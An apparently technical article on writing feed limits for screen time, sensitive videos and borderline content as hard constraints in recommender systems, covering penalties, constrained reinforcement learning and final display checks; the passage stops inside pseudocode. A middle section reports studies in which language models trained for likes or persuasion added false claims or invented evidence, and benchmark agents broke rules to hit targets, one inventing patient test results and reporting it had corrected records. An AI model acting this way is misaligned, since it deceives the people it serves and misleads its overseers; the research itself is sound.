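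A penalty of 1,000 minutes would fix this example but cause trouble if the platform were unsure which videos were sensitive. If it multiplied the penalty by the probability that a video was sensitive, a video with a 1 per cent chance of being sensitive would lose 10 minutes and disappear from the feed. Staff would then have a good reason to lower the penalty, which would bring back the original problem.

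If a platform knew how much harm each video did, it could properly use a penalty of that size, which would let through the videos whose benefits exceeded their harm and block the rest. The owner who declares L2 has judged instead that no amount of extra watch time justifies a third sensitive video. A penalty can enforce that judgement only if it is larger than any difference in predicted watch time that will ever arise.

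### Reaching the limit

A weak optimiser may never reach the limit. If 0.2 per cent of uploads are borderline, a feed that picks videos at random will meet L3. A better prediction model could break the limit, even with the same scoring formula, by finding the borderline videos each user is most likely to watch. But weaker ranking is not always safer, as the untrustworthy posts in Facebook's chronological feed showed.

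In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's four-attribute model of a recommender, a strong optimiser with no minimum set for well-being drove diversity and well-being to zero and ended at a utility of 14.14. If well-being must not fall below 5, the result changes. The squares of the four attributes can't sum to more than 100, and well-being uses up 25. The optimiser leaves diversity at zero and splits the remaining 75 equally between advertising revenue and engagement quality, which gives about 6.12 each. Utility, the sum of the four attributes, rises to 17.25.

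The floor raises utility by more than a fifth, to above its starting value of 16, while the proxy falls from 14.14 to 12.25. But diversity still drops to zero because nothing protects it. Well-being falls from 7 to exactly 5 because the optimiser can trade away any well-being above the floor. An owner who wants well-being to stay near 7 should not expect a floor of 5 to keep it there.

The floor would be unnecessary if the optimiser stopped while well-being was still above 5. Floors of 5 on both diversity and well-being would produce the best possible utility, 20. A single floor of 9 on well-being would leave so little for everything else that utility would end at about 15.2, below its starting value.

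### How selection magnifies errors

A monitor can count only the violations that the platform detects. In a pool of 10,000 videos, 100 might be borderline. If a classifier, a model that sorts videos into categories, finds 90 of these and the platform removes them, the 10 it missed make up 0.1 per cent of the remaining 9,910 videos, a fifth of what L3 allows.

The feed then selects the 50 videos with the highest predicted engagement. If the missed videos are no more engaging than the others, only about one selection in twenty will include any of them. In the worst case, they are the most engaging videos in the pool, and all 10 reach the top 50, making up 20 per cent of it. A much weaker tendency for missed videos to be engaging would also break the limit. If each were 20 times as likely as an ordinary video to reach the top 50, about one would do so on average, giving a share of 2 per cent,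 or four times the limit.

The platform's own figures would show no borderline videos, because the classifier passed all 50. The running budget would not help, since it counts only the videos that the classifier labels as borderline. Enforcement depends on how accurate the classifier is on the videos that the ranking is likely to choose, and its accuracy over the whole pool is a poor guide to that. Creators can make the problem worse by learning what the classifier misses.

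L1 has a similar weakness. Suppose that the platform correctly identifies 900 of its 1,000 users under 16, and that the other 100 have given an adult's age and watch for two hours a day. The monitor would record that every known under-16 stopped getting recommendations after an hour. But the other 100, the teenagers with the most reason to lie about their age, would together watch 100 hours a day beyond the limit.

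### Posts written for likes

People also try to set limits on language models by writing them into the instructions. If training rewards only engagement, the model receives the limit as text but gets no reward for following it.

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested this with two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each model was asked to turn news articles into social media posts that would get the most likes "while staying faithful to the facts". Another language model simulated 20 users, who chose between two posts about the same article. El and Zou then trained each model on the posts that most users preferred. A second version of the training also taught the models to predict the users' comments on both posts.

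Another language model measured disinformation by checking whether each post contained a number or quantitative claim that was not in the article. After training with comments, Qwen's posts won 57.5 per cent of comparisons with the untrained model's posts, and the share containing disinformation rose from 1.66 to 4.79 per cent. In one case, an article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing, and the trained model's post gave 80. The same training also made Llama's posts more popular, but the share containing disinformation fell from 7.78 to 5.53 per cent.

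El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated users defined by age, income and similar traits instead of short biographies. The table gives the percentage of posts with disinformation.

| Model and training | Users with biographies | Users with demographic profiles |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, untrained | 1.66 | 2.70 |
| Qwen, preferred posts | 3.97 | 2.38 |
| Qwen, preferred posts and comments | 4.79 | 4.79 |
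| Llama, untrained | 7.78 | 5.86 |
| Llama, preferred posts | 6.64 | 4.39 |
| Llama, preferred posts and comments | 5.53 | 5.66 |

Training made posts more popular in all eight comparisons but increased disinformation in only three, all of them with Qwen. The untrained models had no contact with the simulated users, but their rates differ between the two columns by 1 to 2 points, so some of the other differences in the table may also be due to chance. Qwen's rise after training with comments is the most convincing result because it appears with both sets of users.

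The measure is narrow. It counts numbers that the model worked out correctly from the article, and misses false statements that contain no number. El and Zou also found that real people preferred the trained Llama model's text in 56 per cent of choices, but they tested this on sales descriptions, not social media posts.

The instruction never worked as an invariant in this experiment. Both models broke it before any training. Training reduced Llama's rate, so the experiment doesn't show that optimising for likes always makes posts less truthful, but Llama still broke the instruction in more than one post in twenty afterwards.

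### Rewarding persuasion

Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, studied what might make such instructions more effective. Their models argued for the prosecution in historical trials from London's Old Bailey and were rewarded for persuasion rather than engagement. A second language model played a juror, and the reward was almost entirely the increase in that juror's belief that the defendant was guilty. The prompt told the models to be honest, and each case came with a fixed list of evidence, which made invented claims easier to spot.

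When the juror's belief began at 10 per cent, 100 steps of training raised the average increase in belief from 0.49 to 0.86 for a model with 4 billion parameters, and from 0.37 to 0.86 for one with 8 billion. Invented claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. Wei and colleagues found that misrepresentation, invented evidence and just telling the juror what to believe were among the tactics most strongly associated with success. Logical argument was also associated with success, but the reward did not distinguish between honest and dishonest persuasion.

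They then tried several remedies:

- **More detailed instructions.** The researchers listed 31 permitted tactics and 11 forbidden ones. This reduced the use of forbidden tactics by 6 per cent in the smaller model and 14 per cent in the larger before training, but the benefit faded as training went on. In their written reasoning, models sometimes identified a tactic as forbidden and then used it anyway.
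- **Good examples.** Training first on honest arguments by a stronger model, GPT-5.4-mini, reduced forbidden tactics by 45 and 16 per cent. This benefit also shrank during later training, though it did not disappear.
- **A penalty.** Subtracting 0.3 from the reward for each forbidden tactic reduced their use by 55 to 57 per cent, or by 60 to 72 per cent in models that had also learned from GPT-5.4-mini's examples.
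- **Practice at spotting inventions.** Models became almost perfect at recognising invented claims but used forbidden tactics about as often as before.

The penalty helped most because it changed what the reward favoured, but it also made the models less persuasive. Training with the penalty but not the examples increased the juror's shift in belief by only about a quarter, whereas training without the penalty had increased it by three quarters in the smaller model and more than doubled it in the larger one.

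Under this penalty, a forbidden tactic was still worth using if it raised the juror's belief by more than 0.3. The penalty was also the same however often a tactic appeared, so a model that had invented one piece of evidence could invent five more without further penalty. This may be one reason false and distorted claims were harder to reduce than coercive tactics. The same language model played the juror, identified forbidden tactics for the penalty and counted them in the results, so some of the apparent improvement could come from tactics it failed to recognise.

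Wei and colleagues studied small models and simulated jurors, and real people might be harder to fool. The most important result for feeds is that the remedies differed in effect. Telling a model about a limit, or teaching it to recognise violations, did little once training rewarded something else.

### Agents with performance targets

A target in the instructions can create a conflict even without further training. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on 40 office tasks, each with rules to follow and a numerical target. The models worked as agents, able to run commands and edit files over many steps. In one task, an agent had to invite at least 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial, but only 30 qualified. Another 25 had test results just above the cut-off. One model described those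 results as probable data entry errors, replaced them with invented ones and reported that it had corrected the records.

Li and colleagues tested 12 models, with two versions of the instructions for each task. Four language models scored each run, excluding any model's judgement of its own work. Claude Opus 4.7 broke no rules in 80 runs. GPT-5.5 broke them in 21.2 per cent of runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 43.8 per cent and Grok 4.20 in 62.8 per cent. Nine of the 12 models broke the rules in at least a quarter of their runs. In three tasks about content moderation, the violation rates across all models were 8.3, 37.5 and 41.7 per cent.

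One version of the instructions demanded that the agent hit the target, and the other only described the target as important or desirable. With the softer version, Grok's rate of rule-breaking fell from 69.2 to 56.4 per cent, but GPT-5.5's rose from 17.5 to 25.0 per cent. Rates also varied widely with the setting. In two tasks that involved checking experimental results against statistical thresholds, models broke the rules in 66.7 per cent of runs when preparing a journal submission and 4.5 per cent when preparing a grant renewal.

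Ignorance of the rules doesn't explain most of the violations. When Li and colleagues asked the models to judge their own misconduct afterwards, the 11 that had broken rules recognised between 61 and 96 per cent of their violations as unethical. Newer models were not reliably better. Five of nine had lower violation rates than their predecessors and four had higher ones, though only the increases for Grok and GPT were clearly larger than chance.

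These rates do not predict how often agents break rules in ordinary work. The researchers designed the tasks so that rules and targets would clash, left loopholes for agents to find, and had language models score the results without human checks. Claude had no failures on 40 tasks, which shows that a model can respect written limits under this kind of pressure. But by the researchers' statistical bound, its true failure rate on similar tasks could still be as high as 8.8 per cent. An owner who used such an agent to tune a feed would still need something outside the agent to enforce L1, L2 and L3.

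## Writing an invariant as a hard constraint

A monitor can apply a limit only after someone has turned it into a calculation that specifies the quantity to measure, the scope of the measurement, the limit itself, and what the software should assume when a measurement is missing. The result is a hard constraint, which rules out every option that would violate it, however much engagement that option would add.

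| | L1 | L2 | L3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Minutes watched, *m* | Sensitive videos | Borderline share of recommended views |
| Scope | One user under 16, one day | Any 10 videos in a row shown to one user | The whole platform, one week |
| Limit | Recommend only if m < 60 | s₁ + s₂ + … + s₁₀ ≤ 2 | B ÷ N < 0.005 |
| If the measurement is missing | Treat an unknown age as under 16 | Treat an unlabelled video as sensitive | Count an unlabelled video as borderline |

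Each *s* is 1 for a sensitive video and 0 for any other. *B* is the number of borderline views, and *N* is the total number of recommended views.

The original sentences left several choices open. L1 needs a start to the day, such as midnight where the user is. It also needs a way to recognise a user, because a teenager with two accounts could watch for 60 minutes on each. Even then, L1 permits a recommendation at minute 59, and if that video lasts half an hour, the user finishes at minute 89. An owner who wants recommended viewing to end by minute 60 needs a stricter rule:

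m + length of the next video ≤ 60

L3 compares two totals, so whether one more borderline view is acceptable depends on everything else people watch that week. It has the same form as precision, the share of a classifier's selections that are correct. Kumar, Narasimhan and Cotter (2021), in *Implicit Rate-Constrained Optimization of Non-decomposable Objectives*, discuss such measures, which are hard to optimise because they are not simple averages over individual items. With a fixed limit, multiplying both sides by *N* removes the difficulty:

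B − 0.005 × N < 0

Each borderline view adds 0.995 to a running total, and every other view subtracts 0.005. The total must be below zero at the end of the week.

Under the last row of the table, the software treats anything unmeasured as the worst case. If it instead treated missing labels as harmless, a broken classifier would make the feed look compliant. But the rule would also cut off recommendations after an hour for adults who haven't confirmed their age. And if 3 per cent of recommended views went to videos too new to have labels, the platform would record a borderline share of at least 3 per cent, six times the limit, even if none of those videos was borderline. The owner would probably have to keep new videos out of recommendations until the classifier had processed them.

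### Filtering the allowed options

The simplest encoding is a filter, which removes every forbidden option before the ranking model's scores count. For L2, the software looks at the last nine videos the user saw and computes

allowed videos = { v : s_v + sensitive videos among the last nine ≤ 2 }

The recommender then shows the highest-scoring allowed video. For L1, the allowed set is empty once a user under 16 reaches 60 minutes, so the app shows a break screen.

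A filter guarantees that no recommendation breaks the limit, however high its score, provided that the labels are right and the software applies the filter to every recommendation. According to PPC Land, X's feed filters out posts that contain words the user has muted, but only lowers the scores of additional posts by the same author.

A filter can lose engagement because it is applied one step at a time. Suppose L2 leaves room for one more sensitive video. The best one available now would add half a minute of watch time over an ordinary video, and another, three places later, would add five minutes. The filter allows the first and then blocks the second, although showing the second instead would also satisfy the limit.

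The labels also depend on a cutoff that someone has to choose, because a classifier usually gives each video a score. A lower cutoff catches more sensitive videos but also blocks more ordinary ones. Kumar and colleagues note that if a model gives every example a different score, adjusting the cutoff alone can meet any feasible target for an error rate, such as missing at most 2 per cent of sensitive videos. They also developed a way to train the model for the cutoff that meets the target. It often did better than existing methods, particularly for extreme targets, which an invariant tends to need. Even then, the ranking may favour the videos that the classifier misses.

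### Choosing a whole slate

Software can avoid some of a filter's waste by choosing all ten videos together. Let x_v be 1 if video *v* is in the slate and 0 if it isn't, and let w_v be its predicted watch time. For a user who has seen nothing yet, the problem is

maximise Σ w_v × x_v

subject to Σ x_v = 10 and Σ s_v × x_v ≤ 2

This is an integer program, an optimisation problem whose variables must be whole numbers. Any slate it returns meets L2, because the constraint excludes slates with three sensitive videos.

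For later slates, the program must also choose the order of the videos and check every run of ten that crosses from the previous slate. For each place *k* from 1 to 10,

sensitive videos among the last 10 − k already shown + sensitive videos in the first k places ≤ 2

If the previous slate ended with two sensitive videos, the first eight places in the current slate must hold ordinary videos. Places nine and ten may hold sensitive ones.

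Integer programs can be very slow to solve, but L2 is an easy case because it involves only two types of video. *Ranking with Fairness Constraints* (2017) gives an exact method for problems that limit how many items of each type can appear in the top places. The best ranking always lists items of the same type in descending order of score, so the method only needs to track how many of each type it has used. For a first slate of ten with at most two sensitive videos, there are 30 combinations to consider.

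### The price of a limit

Suppose that the pool has six sensitive videos that would each hold the user for 9 minutes, and plenty of ordinary ones that would each hold the user for 6. Without L2, the best slate has all six sensitive videos and four ordinary ones:

6 × 9 + 4 × 6 = 78 minutes

With L2, it has two sensitive videos and eight ordinary ones:

2 × 9 + 8 × 6 = 66 minutes

The limit reduces the slate's watch time by 12 minutes. Raising the limit from two sensitive videos to three would replace a 6-minute video with a 9-minute one, so the slate would gain 3 minutes. This gain is the shadow price, which is how much the objective would rise if the constraint were loosened by one unit. The owner can use it to judge how strong the temptation to relax the limit is.

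Subtracting the shadow price from each sensitive video's score would not replace the limit, for the same reason that the earlier penalties failed.

| Penalty per sensitive video | Sensitive videos shown | Watch time |
|---|---|---|
| Below 3 | 6 | 78 |
| Exactly 3 | Any number from 0 to 6 | 60 to 78 |
| Above 3 | 0 | 60 |

At exactly 3, every video scores 6, so the slate that complies ties with slates that don't.

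If the sensitive videos had different watch times, a penalty could work for this slate. With watch times of 9.5, 9.2, 8.9 and less, any penalty between 2.9 and 3.2 would leave exactly two sensitive videos ahead of the ordinary ones. But another user's sensitive videos might have watch times of 12, 11.5 and 11, and all three would still outrank the ordinary videos after the same penalty. The right penalty depends on the user and the pool, even though the limit is the same for everyone.

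Tkachenko, Dhaouadi and Jedidi (2022) predict a separate set of shadow prices for each user in *Scaling up Ranking under Constraints for Live Recommendations*. They want to compute a ranking within 50 milliseconds so that users don't notice a delay. Ordinary solvers generally struggle to do this, and even specialised ones fail with more than about 500 items and five constraints. They calculate the shadow prices in advance for a sample of users and train a model to predict them for everyone else. When a user opens the app, the software only has to adjust the scores by the predicted shadow prices and sort the items.

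To calculate the prices, they turn the integer program into a linear program, which is easier to solve, by letting each x_v take any value between 0 and 1. A value of one third means the video appears in a third of the slates, which the software picks at random. In the example, one solution gives each sensitive video a value of one third. The software could do this by showing all six in a third of the slates and none in the rest. Slates would average two sensitive videos and 66 minutes, as before, but a third of them would break L2.

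Ties also cause trouble. In one of Tkachenko and colleagues' examples, four items compete for four places and a valued item has to come first. The shadow price is 4, at which rankings with the item first and third both score 14. Raising it very slightly breaks the tie in favour of the compliant ranking. In the L2 example, the same increase would remove every sensitive video, so the slate would comply, but watch time would fall to 60 minutes when 66 were possible.

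In their tests, the rankings were usually compliant and lost little utility. That may be good enough for a goal such as showing more recent films, but an owner who declared L2 would still need to check each slate before the user saw it.

### Limits on averages

A limit on a day's viewing depends on hundreds of recommendations, each of which may affect what the user does next. Engineers often model such problems as a constrained Markov decision process. At each step, the system observes a state, such as the user's recent history, and takes an action, such as recommending a video. The action brings a reward and a cost. The system looks for a policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions, that solves

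maximise E[total reward]

subject to E[total cost] ≤ ε

where E means the expected value, or average, and ε is the limit. For a feed, the reward could be engagement and the cost could be minutes of viewing.

The guarantee covers only the average. Suppose that 90 per cent of users watch for 20 minutes a day and 10 per cent watch for 200. The mean is

0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 200 = 38 minutes

The mean is therefore well below a 60-minute limit, even though a tenth of users watch for more than three hours a day. If the light users' viewing time stayed the same, the heavy users could watch for seven hours a day before the mean reached 60 minutes.

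Other statistics describe the heavy users better, but most still tolerate some violations.

| Limit | Value in the example | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of at most 60 minutes | 38 minutes | Yes |
| At most 5 per cent of users above 60 minutes | 10 per cent | No |
| Mean of at most 60 minutes among the heaviest-viewing tenth | 200 minutes | No |
| No user above 60 minutes | 200 minutes for the heaviest users | No |

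Only the last of these limits caps each user's viewing time. The second would allow one user in twenty to watch all day. The third would allow half of the tenth of users who watch most to watch for 100 minutes if the other half watched for 20.

Lowering the limit on the mean is a poor remedy. If it shortened everyone's viewing by the same proportion, the mean would have to fall to 11.4 minutes to bring the heavy users down to 60, and the light users would get only 6. McMahan and Zhu (2023), in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, prove more generally that a policy that is optimal under a limit on the average can exceed a limit on individual runs by any amount, and that lowering the average limit until every run complies can lose any amount of reward.

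### Adjusting the price over time

The usual way to solve a constrained Markov decision process is to put a price, called a Lagrange multiplier and written λ, on exceeding the limit. If *C* is the expected total cost, the system maximises

E[total reward] − λ × (C − ε)

*Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) relates this to a hard constraint by supposing that an opponent sets λ to hurt the system as much as possible. If the policy meets the limit, the opponent can do no better than set λ to zero. If the policy exceeds the limit, the opponent can raise λ indefinitely, and no reward could make up for the violation.

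Real systems raise λ gradually. Mu, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *LWGR*, use a common rule in a recommender for Alibaba's advertising business:

λ ← max(0, λ + η × (C − ε))

Here *C* is the latest measured cost and η is the step size, which controls how fast the price moves. The price rises when the cost is above the limit, falls when it is below, and never becomes negative. Their limit protects the quality of recommendations by restricting how much accuracy the recommender may lose when it draws on a language model's general knowledge. In a live test, the whole system raised advertising revenue by 1.35 per cent.

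In the L2 slate example, suppose the multiplier starts at zero, the limit is two sensitive videos per slate, and the step size is 0.2. The rule raises the multiplier by 0.8 after each slate with six sensitive videos and lowers it by 0.4 after each slate with none.

| Slate | Price before | Sensitive videos shown | Price after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 6 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 6 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 1.6 | 6 | 2.4 |
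| 4 | 2.4 | 6 | 3.2 |
| 5 | 3.2 | 0 | 2.8 |
| 6 | 2.8 | 6 | 3.6 |
| 7 | 3.6 | 0 | 3.2 |
| 8 | 3.2 | 0 | 2.8 |

The last three rows then repeat forever. The average approaches two sensitive videos per slate, as the limit requires, but no slate contains exactly two.

The average has to settle down because the price keeps a record of past violations. Each update adds at least η × (C − ε), so after *T* slates

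average excess over the limit ≤ (final price − starting price) ÷ (η × T)

In the example, the price never goes above 3.6, so the average excess after T slates is at most 18 ÷ T videos per slate, which is 1.8 after ten slates and 0.018 after a thousand. The same argument works for any system whose price stays bounded. The bound doesn't limit the excess in any particular slate, and a user who visits during the first four slates gets 24 sensitive videos out of 40.

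A smaller step makes the price steadier but slower to respond. With a step size of 0.02, the first 38 slates would all contain six sensitive videos. Starting the price above 3 would avoid the initial run of violations, but not the later cycle. On a large platform, *C* would usually be an average over many users, which brings back the problem of the heavy viewers.

Moor, Kretschman and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Primal-Dual Decoding for Multiobjective Generative Recommender Systems*, apply the idea within a single playlist at Spotify. Their model builds the playlist one track at a time, and each playlist should contain a minimum number of tracks from a designated group. The software adds a bonus to the scores of those tracks and recalculates it after each choice. If a playlist of ten needs three designated tracks, the target is an average of 0.3 designated tracks per place. With a starting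 bonus of 1 and a step size of 1, the bonus drops to about 0.50 if the first track is from the group and rises to about 1.35 if it isn't.

In a test with about a million users, the designated tracks' share of streams rose by 5.44 per cent, compared with 3.60 per cent when the bonus was fixed. Total listening time did not fall. Skips rose by 0.16 per cent, compared with 0.42 per cent with the fixed bonus.

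A playlist can still end up short of the minimum. Moor and colleagues prove a bound on the shortfall, and the bound shrinks as the step size grows, but larger steps can also make the playlist less relevant to the listener. A filter could guarantee the minimum whenever enough designated tracks were available. It would allow only designated tracks once the number of empty places equalled the number of designated tracks still needed.

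### Kuaishou's constrained systems

Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, has used constrained reinforcement learning in its live product. Cai, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *Two-Stage Constrained Actor-Critic for Short Video Recommendation*, describe a system that recommends one video at a time and records how long the user watches and whether they like it, share it or follow its creator. They state the problem as

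maximise E[total watch time]

subject to E[total likes] ≥ a minimum, with similar minimums for follows, shares and other interactions

This system therefore maximises the quantity that L1 restricts, and its constraints protect other forms of engagement. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Short Video Recommendation* (Cai, Zhan and colleagues, 2022), an earlier paper from the company, gives the commercial reason. Platforms compete for scarce attention, but a user can share or comment on several platforms, so shares and comments "could be sacrificed mildly".

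If watch time and interactions are simply added together, watch time dominates even with a multiplier on the interactions, because every view produces some watch time while dozens may pass without a share or a like. The researchers therefore train separate models to estimate the value of each. They first train a policy that maximises interactions, then a second policy for watch time, with a penalty for choosing videos very differently from the first.

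With one interaction policy, the second policy aims for

probability of a video ∝ probability under the interaction policy × exp(watch-time advantage ÷ λ)

where the advantage is how much more total watch time a video should produce than the policy's average. Suppose that the interaction policy picks video A 80 per cent of the time and video B 20 per cent, and that B's advantage is one minute greater. If λ is 10, the new policy picks B about 22 per cent of the time. If λ is 1, it picks B 40 per cent of the time, and if λ is 0.2, 97 per cent. The formula keeps the two policies similar but contains no minimum number of likes or shares.

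The team compared the system with Kuaishou's standard ranking in a one-day live test. They consider changes of 0.1 per cent in watch time and 1 per cent in interactions statistically significant.

| Policy | Watch time | Shares | Downloads | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single policy for the combined reward | +0.309% | −0.707% | +0.153% | −1.313% |
| Interactions only (first stage) | +0.117% | +5.008% | +1.952% | −0.101% |
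| Two-stage | +0.379% | +3.376% | +1.733% | −0.619% |

The two-stage policy beat the single one on all four measures, and Kuaishou adopted it across the platform. The 2022 paper reports almost the same results for its version, which ran on 5 per cent of users. In that test, watch time rose by 0.336 per cent and shares by 3.324 per cent, while comments fell by 0.618 per cent.

These results show that the method balances several kinds of engagement well, but not that it enforces a limit. In the 2022 paper, Cai and colleagues explain that they kept the multiplier fixed for one competing method because the right constraint level was hard to determine. The two-stage method doesn't need a level either, since its multiplier only sets how closely the second policy follows the first. Comments fell in both tests, and the researchers attributed the decline to a natural trade-off with watch time.

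In tests on logged data, the two-stage method raised estimated watch time by 2.23 per cent and reduced the rate at which users marked videos with "hate" by about 19 per cent, compared with a policy that copied the platform's past recommendations. A different method, which sought to balance all the signals without prioritising any, reduced "hate" responses by 57 per cent but lowered watch time by 7.4 per cent. Cai and colleagues judged this method unsuitable because the main goal was watch time, but an owner who cared more about unwanted videos might have chosen it.

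*Recommendation as Generation* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a later Kuaishou system that makes personalised video adverts. It maximises feedback such as clicks and purchases, subject to minimum scores for video quality and for how well the advert matches the user's interests. To keep the penalty weight from swinging as it does in the L2 example, the system uses a PID controller, a standard engineering device that adjusts the weight according to the current violation, its accumulated total and how fast it is changing. The full system raised advertising revenue by 1.87 per cent over a strong existing recommender. The minimums came from the average scores of an earlier version of the model, and an advert can still fall below them if its other rewards are high enough to outweigh the penalty.

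*ConAlign* (2026) made watch time the constraint in a test on 10 per cent of Kuaishou's traffic. The constraint was meant to keep watch time from dropping, so it served the opposite purpose to L1. Retention and the diversity of recommendations improved, while watch time changed by 0.075 per cent (margin of error −0.06 to +0.20).

### Carrying the remaining budget

A system can enforce a limit for every user by keeping a running record of how much of the limit each one has left. For the stricter version of L1, a user under 16 starts the day with a budget of z = 60 minutes. The software updates it after each video:

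z ← z − minutes watched

It then recommends only videos no longer than *z*. With 4 minutes left, it can recommend a 3-minute video but not a 5-minute one. To cover replays, the app would have to subtract replay time too and stop playback when *z* reaches zero.

McMahan and Zhu call this an anytime constraint. If c_t is the cost of step *t* and *B* is now the budget, the condition is

P[c₁ + c₂ + … + c_k ≤ B for every step k] = 1

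The probability of staying within the budget at every step must be 1, so a low average cost doesn't make up for a single violation. The method adds the total cost so far to the state and permits an action only if none of its possible costs would push the total over the budget. Because the constraint determines which actions are allowed, ordinary reinforcement learning can find the best policy that uses only those actions.

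The system needs each user's total watch time as an input. A policy based only on the user's current interests can't distinguish someone who has watched for 10 minutes from someone who has watched for 59. It must either recommend cautiously to everyone or risk exceeding the limit for some users, and McMahan and Zhu show that either choice can be arbitrarily bad.

Every step must also have a permitted action. L1 always has one, because a break screen uses no minutes. L2 might not have one if a user's pool contained only sensitive videos and the app had to show something. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) addresses this problem in systems that learn from existing logs. The method identifies combinations of state and remaining budget from which a safe action will always be available, and restricts the policy to actions that keep the system within those combinations.

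Keeping within the budget is easier than using it well. Suppose a user has 10 minutes left and the pool holds one 6-minute video and two 5-minute ones. A filter that favours the longest allowed video picks the first, leaving 4 minutes that neither of the others fits. A system that plans ahead shows the two shorter videos and fills all 10 minutes. This is a small case of the knapsack problem, which is to pack the most valuable set of items into a limited space. McMahan and Zhu use the connection to prove that finding the best policy is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every large case quickly. For L1, rounding each length up to a whole minute leaves only 61 possible budgets, from 0 to 60, so this part of the problem stays small. Rounding down would let the feed use more of the allowance but could take users slightly over it.

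The running budget that replaced L3 also works as an anytime constraint, but it refills as people watch. The budget for L1 can only shrink, because a view can't be undone.

Sootla and colleagues also put the remaining budget into the state, but they leave every action available and make the penalty infinite once the budget is used up. The policy can then learn to be more careful as the budget runs down. They varied the starting budget during training and got one policy that could handle a range of limits. This would suit a feed where parents could choose a limit of 30 or 90 minutes.

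Learning algorithms can't easily use infinite costs, so the researchers replaced infinity with a large number. That turns the limit back into a penalty, though a much better informed one, and a policy trained this way may still exceed the limit. For L1, the feed could use such a policy to plan the user's hour, followed by a filter that blocks any video longer than the time left.

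## Enforcing the constraint in a running system

A constraint protects users only if some part of the running system applies it. The company can apply it in training, in the scoring weights, just before an item appears, or when deciding whether to launch a change. Outsiders can also audit the result, but each of these methods misses some violations.

| Where | When it acts | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
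| Training | While the ranking model learns | Situations missing from the training data, and later changes to the scoring weights |
| Tuned weights | Every day or so | Violations that affect one user or slate but barely move the average |
| Final check | Before each item appears | Mislabelled items, and any part of the app that skips the check |
| Launch decision | Before a change reaches everyone | Small losses that add up, and drift that no launch caused |
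| Outside audit | Afterwards, on a sample | Rare or brief violations |

Training alone is a poor safeguard. A ranking model can learn to give sensitive videos low predictions, but staff keep changing the weights in the formula that uses those predictions, and a new weight can put the videos back on top. The model also changes whenever engineers retrain it on newer data. Chang, Wu and colleagues (2025) report in *ACT* that a routine retraining at YouTube typically moves one of the company's secondary metrics by 0.8 per cent, even if nothing else in the system changes.

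### Tuning the weights to a target

YouTube uses Automated Constraint Targeting (ACT) to keep secondary metrics from falling below set levels when engineers change something else. The ranking formula contains an adjustable weight for each of these metrics, and setting every weight to zero gives the original ranking. ACT looks for the weights that solve

minimise w₁² + w₂² + … + wₙ²

subject to Sᵢ(w) ≥ εᵢ for every metric i

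where Sᵢ(w) is the value of metric i under those weights and εᵢ is the lowest acceptable value. Keeping the sum of squares small keeps the scores close to the original ones.

The hard part is estimating Sᵢ for weights that YouTube has never used, because ordinary logs cover only videos shown under the existing ranking. For a small fraction of requests, YouTube therefore picks two candidate videos at random, shows them in prominent positions and records what the user does. For any set of weights, the software can then work out which video in each pair would score higher, and it estimates the metric by averaging over these winners.

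In an invented example, the metric is the share of videos with some property, and each of five pairs contains one video with the property and one without. The video with the property leads by 0.5 points in one pair and trails by 0.15, 0.55, 1.15 and 2 points in the others. With no adjustment, videos with the property win one pair in five, so the estimate is 20 per cent. Adding 0.6 points to each of them reverses two pairs and raises the estimate to 60 per cent. If the minimum is 60 per cent and ACT tries weights in steps of 0.1, it chooses 0.6, because 0.5 would reverse only one pair.

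ACT repeats the process regularly, for example every day, so the weights follow changes in the model and in users' behaviour. It computes separate weights for the live system and for each experimental version, so an experiment can't look good only because a secondary metric got worse. The method can search several weights together, but YouTube tunes them one at a time to save computation. When the researchers reversed the order for two metrics, the first one got the same weight as before.

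Across 100 past A/B tests, the estimates correlated at 0.82 with the changes measured live, so they account for about two thirds of the variation in live results.

To test the whole method, Chang and colleagues altered the ranking model in ways they knew would disturb two secondary metrics. They ran the altered versions on live traffic, once with a weight fixed by staff and once with the weight set by ACT.

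| Metric | Fixed weight | ACT |
|---|---|---|
| A property of the videos | −13.40% | −2.25% (−2.32 to −2.18) |
| Ranking of different formats | +0.39% | +0.03% (−0.06 to +0.11) |

ACT prevented about five sixths of the fall in the first metric, a large improvement over a fixed weight. It also removed a rise in the second metric, probably because using the smallest weight that meets a minimum eliminates any surplus above that minimum.

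The remaining fall of 2.25 per cent is almost three times what a routine retraining causes, and far outside the margin of error. ACT therefore keeps an average near a target, which is not the same as enforcing an invariant. The metric can fall between tunings, and it can look acceptable while some users' feeds are far below the minimum. ACT could still be useful alongside a hard constraint. If it kept L3's borderline share near 0.4 per cent, the running budget that enforces the 0.5 per cent limit would rarely have to block anything. It could not help with L1, because L1 has to hold for each teenager.

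ACT works like a thermostat, which measures the temperature and corrects it after it has drifted. De Pasquale and colleagues apply control theory, the study of such self-correcting systems, to recommenders as a whole. They treat the recommender, its users and its creators as three linked parts, each with an internal state that changes in response to the others. For a user,

next state = f(current state, recommendation)

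where the state might include opinions and interests. The user's clicks then change the recommender's predictions, and creators move towards whatever gets attention.

The paper concerns fairness, including the range of views that users see and the attention that lesser-known creators get. De Pasquale and colleagues think it is more natural to treat fairness as a soft constraint, optimised over a period, than as a hard constraint at every step. Enforcing it at every step may greatly reduce short-term engagement. A correction at a single moment also doesn't stop the feedback, so the unfairness can return. This is a good argument when the aim is an average, such as variety over a month. It doesn't apply to L1, whose owner has decided that a short session tomorrow does not make up for a third hour tonight.

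### A final check before display

Of the five, only a check just before display can rule out a violation for each user. The pseudocode below enforces the stricter version of L1, which requires recommended viewing to end by minute 60.

```
LIMIT = 60   # minutes of recommended viewing per day

# The feed, autoplay and notifications all call this function
# before they play a recommended video.
function request_play(user, video):
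    if user.verified_age >= 16:       # an unknown age fails this test
        return PLAY
    reply = counter.reserve(user, today, video.minutes, LIMIT)
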